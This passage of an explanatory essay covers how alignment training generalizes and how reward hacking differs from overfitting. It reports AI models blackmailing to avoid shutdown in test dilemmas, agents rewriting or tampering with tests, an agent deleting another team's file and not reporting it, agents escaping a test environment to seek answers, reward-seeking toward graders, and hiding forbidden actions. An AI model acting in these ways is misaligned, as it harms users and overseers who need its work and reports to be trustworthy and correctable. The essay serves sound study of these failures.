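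The reply makes the precedent much less convincing, but it doesn't show that alignment will carry over. Pope accepts that AI abilities could still grow quickly if AI systems speed up AI research or seek out their own training data, but expects alignment methods mostly to keep working if that happens, partly because existing methods, such as training on human feedback, work well with earlier advances such as better optimizers and more efficient use of data. But those advances barely changed the situations in which people used models. The move from chat to agents changed them more, and Anthropic's work on Claude 4 shows that its alignment training failed to carry over.

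### Why competence might carry further than values

Another argument for the same asymmetry, which doesn't rely on evolution, starts from the preference for simple solutions. This preference helps a learner make predictions because patterns in the world tend to be simple, and almost any task rewards skill at prediction. If a developer makes a mistake in setting up a programming task, a model that learns to work around the mistake still becomes a better problem-solver. Training can more easily instill the wrong values. If raters slightly prefer flattery to honesty, the simplest policy that earns the highest reward includes flattery, and a preference for simplicity doesn't remove it.

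Competent systems also correct their own mistakes. If a model has learned a wrong conversion between miles and kilometers, its route estimates will conflict with other facts, and it can trace the error and fix it. Successful flattery produces no comparable conflict. A model that has learned to flatter may detect that it does so, but whether it tries to stop depends on the values it already has.

This is a good reason to expect some asymmetry, but the argument has limits. A model that wants to do what its developers intended could correct a misunderstanding of their intentions as it would any other factual error. Developers would first have to give it that desire, and the argument doesn't show that this is especially hard. Correcting errors in competence also depends on clear feedback, which many tasks don't provide. The best models in Humanity's First Exam could count but didn't reliably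 notice when they had miscounted.

Emergent misalignment shows that values learned in a narrow setting can generalize widely, but not always in the direction the developers want.

### A coin at the end of every level

The standard example of an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but doesn't pursue the intended goal also comes from the 2022 study by Langosco and colleagues, which described the agent that collected keys it couldn't use. They trained another agent on a video game in which it had to jump over obstacles, avoid enemies and reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

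The goals "get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor the intended goal of getting the coin. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

The bound on shifts explains why even a few levels with a randomly placed coin can help. If the coin is always in one place in training but always somewhere else in use, *w* is infinite. If it is in a random place in 2% of training levels, *w* is about 50, so an agent that fails on 0.1% of all training levels can fail on at most about 5% of levels in use, apart from sampling error. This applies only to variation the developers thought to include, so moving the coin around doesn't teach the agent what to do if the coin is a different color.

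The agent began with random weights and had no concept of a coin. A language model already has concepts of honesty and harm from pretraining, so it may learn the intended rule from less varied examples, though pretraining also gives it concepts for rival rules.

### Ethical advice and test-like training

Anthropic tested how alignment training in language models carries over to new situations after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of the engineer's affair, which it could use for blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of the relevant training data was ordinary chat without tool use, which was enough for models used mostly for chat but not for agents. They suggest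 that in the unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI.

They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it took the harmful action, averaged over three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
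|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data look least like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without tools. Yet training on them had the same effect as training on a test-like dataset 28 times as large. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of its behavior. Training directly on test-like cases improved the test score without reducing misbehavior on held-out audits, which makes the test less useful as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like the test's, almost never blackmailed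 anyone during the test, but in situations very unlike those dilemmas it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The advice data were also chats without tools, so the change from chat to tools can't be the whole reason the original safety training failed. Kutasov and colleagues think the reasons given in the responses made the difference. To produce the advice data, they had Claude compare each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrite the response. Without the rewriting, harmful actions rose to 19%. But rewriting may also have improved the responses in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. It also doesn't rule out that training made the model better at recognizing tests.

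In another experiment, training on a large set of texts about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described only ordinary difficult conversations. Scores on the dilemmas also improved faster when the researchers varied the harmful requests used in reinforcement learning by adding descriptions of tools and more complicated instructions, although the model never needed the tools.

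These results count against the claim that alignment never generalizes, but they don't show that Claude's values are right in every situation. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss situations in which Claude would take harmful actions, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting flawed rewards. The experiments used older, mostly mid-sized models, although Anthropic has applied the methods to every production model since Opus 4.5.

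In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also found fixes that generalized. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. All ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the result doesn't cover failures that researchers can't yet measure.

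### When character training stays narrow

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), gave a less favorable overall assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions serious incidents, including AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on real people and trying to conceal forbidden actions.

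The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues searched many datasets for the ones that generalized best, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Kutasov and colleagues also found some narrow effects. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5. Part of the training had apparently taught the models facts about a character called Claude without making them act on those facts in every role.

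In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI found little benefit from a similar method. Between pretraining and the later stages, it trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests of chats and agents, the kind of documents used made no substantial difference.

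Differences in later training may explain some of the disagreement. In Anthropic's experiment, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behavior. That is an easier test than reasoning training, which may not reward the trait. But the studies also used different models and documents, and nobody appears to have varied these factors one at a time.

### What determines how far a trait carries

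A distribution shift removes the guarantee that a model will behave as it did in training, but it doesn't determine how the model will behave. Good behavior learned from giving advice in chats carried over to agents using tools, while training on dilemmas much closer to the test did little to reduce other kinds of misbehavior. Distance from the training data in subject or format is therefore, on its own, a poor predictor of whether good behavior will carry over.

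Earlier training can strongly affect how a model generalizes from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values their developers wanted, then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values in new situations, depending on which documents they had been trained on first, because the examples fitted both sets of values.

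Reinforcement learning can then strengthen or weaken a trait through its correlation with reward. Biologists describe this kind of selection with the Price equation. If *z* is the strength of a trait in each of a model's attempts, and *v* is the relative weight that training gives the attempt, with an average of 1, the change in the average trait is

$$\Delta\bar z=\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(v,z)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[v\,\Delta z]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

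Suppose half of the attempts include double-checking and get a weight of 1.1, while the others get 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so the share with double-checking rises from 50% to 55%. The second term covers changes in the trait itself as it is passed on.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a language model's internal features as the model trained on school mathematics problems. The researchers measured the features at layer 12 and trained only the layers after it, which removed the transmission term. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it later became stronger or weaker, though the size and course of the change varied between features. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

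Training can reinforce a trait that happens to accompany successful attempts, even if the trait contributes nothing to them. It can weaken good traits in the same way. If honesty about an unfinished task lowers reward in enough training environments, training selects against honesty in those environments, whatever the model learned from documents beforehand.

Developers can respond by adding training cases in which the intended trait and its rivals lead to different behavior, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes varying the kinds of decisions and their contexts, including decisions about whether to evade human control. It also warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. A model that recognizes that a chance to seize power is invented may learn only how to behave in such exercises. Developers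 can't safely offer it a real chance, so *w* remains infinite for that case, and they have to judge how the model would behave from how well the trait carried across other shifts.

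## Reward hacking and benchmark gaming compared with overfitting

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns reward, including behavior the developers never intended. People often call this problem, known as reward hacking, a kind of overfitting, because in both cases a model's score goes up while the quality of its work doesn't. If they are right, the usual remedies for overfitting should work, and the problem should shrink as developers train on more tasks.

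### Why a score can be too high

Take a coding agent that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests. Let Ŝ be its average score on the training tasks and *S* its expected score on new tasks from the same source. Let *V* be its true performance on those new tasks, as a careful reviewer would judge it. Then

$$\hat S-V=\underbrace{(\hat S-S)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{(S-V)}_{\text{measurement error}}$$

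Overfitting makes the sampling error large. The sampling error is the generalization gap, written for a score instead of a loss, and it shrinks as the number of training tasks grows. The measurement error doesn't depend on the number of tasks. If the agent has learned to rewrite the tests so that they always pass, it can do the same on new tasks, and its held-out score will be as high as its training score. Adding more tasks with the same kind of test would only make the estimate of the inflated score more precise.

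Developers can tell which error they have by scoring held-out tasks with the training measure and then with a better one, such as expert review. If the training measure gives a lower score on held-out tasks than on training tasks, the model has overfitted. This happened to the model that learned to write verified programs, where the proof checker's verdicts were correct throughout. If the score drops only under expert review, the training measure is flawed.

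### Picking the best of 100 answers

When a program selects the answer with the highest score on an imperfect measure, that score tends to overstate the answer's quality, even without any training. Suppose the program generates 100 answers, and each score is the answer's true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Because true value and error have the same distribution, on average half of the winning score is error.

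| Procedure | Winner's score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100, one scorer | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Best of 10,000, same scorer | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Best of 100, average of 100 scorers with independent errors | 2.52 | 2.50 | 0.02 |
| Best of 100, average of very many scorers who share half the error variance | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set finds a better answer, but if the measure stays the same, the error in the winning score grows as fast as the true value. Averaging over several scorers removes the errors peculiar to each one, but not the errors they share, such as overrating confident prose. Shared errors are bias in the statistical sense, which is why Hägele and colleagues thought reward hacking deserved relatively more attention.

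In this example, the winner's true value keeps rising as optimization gets harder, from 1.77 to 2.72, even though the measure overstates it by a growing amount. This also counts against the common pessimistic claim that optimizing hard for an imperfect measure always destroys what it was meant to measure.

### When large errors are common

That reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never occur. With normal errors, an answer with score *s* has an expected true value of *s*/2, however high the score. Now suppose the errors have a heavy tail, so that an error exceeds a large number *x* with a probability of about 1/*x*². The density of an error of size *s* − *v* is then proportional to

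$$\frac{1}{(s-v)^3}\approx\frac{1}{s^3}\Big(1+\frac{3v}{s}\Big)$$

where *v* is the true value. Good answers are only slightly overrepresented among those with a high score, and their expected true value is about 3/*s*. That is 0.3 for a score of 10 and 0.03 for a score of 100. Since the best score among *n* answers grows roughly as √*n*, it is around 10 for 100 answers and around 100 for 10,000. Selecting harder therefore brings the true value back towards zero, the average for an answer picked at random.

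The highest-scoring answer can be worse than a random one only if large scoring errors also tend to occur in answers with low true value. This is plausible for agents, because an agent that tampers with a test may leave the real work undone or cause damage in the process.

Many rewards for agents are pass or fail, but task difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose one attempt in 100 passes by tampering. If one attempt in two passes honestly, about 2% of the passing attempts involve tampering. If only one in 10,000 passes honestly, the share rises to 99%. Training reinforces the passing attempts, so a flawed test does the most harm on tasks at the edge of a model's ability.

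### Overoptimizing a reward model

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how a true score can fall while the optimized score rises. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges and called its verdicts the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and then optimized a language model against a proxy. The proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

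$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and further selection lowers the gold score. Picking the best of 100 answers gives a divergence of only 3.6 nats, or *d* = 1.9.

Larger proxies and more labels raised the gold score that optimization could reach. The comparison with overfitting is fair to that extent, because a proxy is a model trained on a finite sample, and more labels make it a better copy of the judge. But the judge in this experiment was correct by definition. Human judges make mistakes, and more labels from them teach the proxy to reproduce those mistakes more accurately.

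Much reinforcement learning since then has used automatic checks, such as unit tests, instead of a learned proxy. These checks have no sampling error of their own, but they can still have gaps, and a capable agent can look for them.

### Repeated use of a test set

Benchmarks are measures too, and developers select on them when they keep the version of a model that scores best. Theorists warned that this could overfit the test set even if no model trained on it. For example, someone could submit 1,000 sheets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and learn only each sheet's total score. If they reverse the answers on every sheet that got less than half right, then answer each question by majority vote of the sheets, they will get about 60% on this test and 50% on any new one.

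The trick works because the final submission depends on all the earlier scores. If the candidates had been fixed in advance, the counting argument for generalization bounds shows that a gap this large would be very unlikely.

Studies before 2020 found little overfitting from reusing test sets. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures, after researchers had used the old ones for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, which the researchers attributed to slightly harder images. The models kept nearly the same order, and each point gained on an old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If developers had been overfitting to the old tests, their later gains should have been smaller on the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions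 and also found little overfitting from repeated submissions. Developers mostly submit models that already work for other reasons, rather than random answers.

### Contamination and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is a different fault, in which the test questions or their answers get into the training data. It can inflate a model's score the first time anyone tests it. Like other memorization, it isn't necessarily overfitting, but the test score no longer estimates performance on new tasks.

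OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark that has this fault and also measures performance incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes hidden tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems.

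In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could pass these only by luck or inside knowledge, a model with neither could score at most about 84%.

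Models get the inside knowledge from contaminated training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, while a judge model checked for hints that gave away the answer. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly request, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning which software version had introduced that parameter.

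OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that others stop too. The research group Epoch AI now labels its page on the benchmark "Flawed". The audit doesn't estimate how many points contamination added, and a model that can reproduce a few repairs when prompted may have gained little from them. But contamination and faulty tests reinforce each other, because remembering a repair is most useful where a test rejects other correct solutions.

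Writing new, private problems fixes contamination, as it would fix overfitting to a test set, but it doesn't fix faulty tests. If the same people wrote 500 more problems in the same way, a similar share would probably have tests that reject correct repairs.

### Models that aim at the grader

A model that cheats may only have learned a habit that happened to earn reward. Or it may represent the grader, the process that scores its outputs, and act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this second case "reward-seeking". A reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

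To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed. They trained one copy on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. Half described graders that favor one way of writing code, and the other half described users who prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy with the preferences swapped. The more the code changed between copies to match the graders' preference, the more reward-seeking the model was. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a model might recognize a test.

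The method needed authorities with opposing preferences because, in a preliminary version with only one authority, models assumed that others shared its preference. A model trying to please users would therefore also follow the grader. With opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whom three specially trained models had learned to please, at least on short Python tasks.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, then tested versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

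| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% broke the promise | 9% | 78 points |

The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, also rose during training, although the trend varied between evaluations. Preferences between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

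These are intermediate versions of an older model, and safety training might change the result. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on how developers run the training or how much of it they do.

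The late version of o3 applied a general rule to a fact it had just learned, so overfitting would be a poor description of the result. A model that had merely memorized its training tasks would have no reason to change its behavior when documents described a new preference of the grader. Such a rule generalizes well as long as there is a grader and the grader is right, but without a grader, nothing connects the model's behavior to what the developers want.

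Højmark and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other goal, as a schemer would. The method does give developers a way to look for reward-seeking that a model never mentions in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning referred to grading.

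### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

The usual remedy for an agent that has learned the wrong rule is more varied training, which worked for the agent that ran past the coin. Reward-seeking is harder to remove this way because developers have to score the model's behavior in every situation they add, and a reward-seeker that predicts the score correctly will do as well as an honest model.

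More varied training may even help reward-seeking spread. Trait Selection Decomposition, a December 2026 framework that Apollo Research wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predicts that more varied training on a fixed computing budget favors strategies that work across environments. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post with a toy model, offers the similar hypothesis that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to dominate.

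Training on more environments can favor reward-seeking over habits that each work in only one. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update in an environment multiplies the weight of every strategy that works there by *e* to the power 0.01. Each habit starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking, which works everywhere. If training uses a single environment, the habit that works there and reward-seeking grow by the same factor, so the habit still has 1,000 times the weight. If training uses 100 environments equally, each habit gets ten updates and grows by about 10%. Reward-seeking gets all 1,000 updates and grows by a factor of about 22,000, so it ends up with about 20 times the weight of any one habit.

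This works only if what a model learns in one environment carries over to others, as a commenter on *Physics of RL* noted. The calculation also applies to good strategies, such as "do what the developers want", which earns reward wherever the reward is accurate. If that strategy fails to earn reward in 5% of environments, it gets 950 updates instead of 1,000, and reward-seeking gains on it by a factor of only 1.6. After 10,000 updates, the factor is about 150. Reward-seeking's advantage over honest work therefore comes from errors in the reward, not from variety alone, and it compounds with longer training.

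Developers can try to remove that advantage with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that an exploit is allowed. Using the exploit then no longer conflicts with doing what the developers want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that the technique could let aligned motivations earn nearly as much reward as any others. Højmark and colleagues think it helps only partly and cite work in which it still led to unwanted generalization.

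### How often agents cheat

Since early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan has published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's later Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%.

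"Cheating" here covers more than fooling a test. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

Gray Swan writes its own scenarios and keeps them private, so the models have probably not trained on them. A model that cheats in 60% of these runs has learned something that carries over to new tasks, which is unlikely for a quirk picked up from particular training problems. A low rate is harder to interpret because the model might recognize the tests and avoid cheating. An average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in one scenario. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%.

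The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates over 475 runs each, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The rates don't fall steadily as models improve, and according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI thinks training methods strongly affect cheating as well as capability. AISI also found that the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them about it was no substitute for monitoring what they did.

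A model that cheats on a test can also do harm outside the test. The news site InternetUA reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Which remedies for overfitting carry over

| Remedy | Against overfitting | Against a wrong measure |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks with the same scoring | Helps | Doesn't help |
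| More varied tasks | Usually helps | Weakens tricks that work in one place, but may favor reward-seeking |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | Helps | Limits exploitation, but rare exploits can remain |
| Early stopping | Helps, guided by the held-out score | Helps only if guided by a better measure |
| Averaging several graders | Helps if they learned from different samples | Removes only errors they don't share |

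Reward hacking differs most clearly from overfitting in how it responds to more data. A model trained on a single mathematics problem still improved on new ones because its reward was correct. If the checker accepts wrong answers, no number of problems would make up for it.

Early stopping requires a measure of quality independent of the reward. A developer who watches only the reward, even on held-out tasks, sees it rise throughout and has no reason to stop. Gao and colleagues could see where quality peaked because they had the gold score. They also found that a penalty on divergence from the original model acted much like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that model. When the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a penalty offers less protection, because a model can make a rare, high-scoring exploit much more common without moving far from the original.

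The direct remedy is to correct the measure, which first requires finding its errors. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Closing a loophole before training is better than punishing its use later. In a small simulation from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a trait that appeared in no attempt could neither spread nor decline, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

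Training against the cheats that developers catch may backfire. A reward-seeking model could learn only that the grader now penalizes a particular trick, and stop using it where it expects the grader to check. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

Agents can also pick up cheating from examples they read while working, without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. Agents were also given a new problem with no record of earlier work. Of those that had once seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32%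 of those that had seen an empty record. Regularizing training would not address examples that agents read while working, so developers also have to keep rejected cheats out of shared records.
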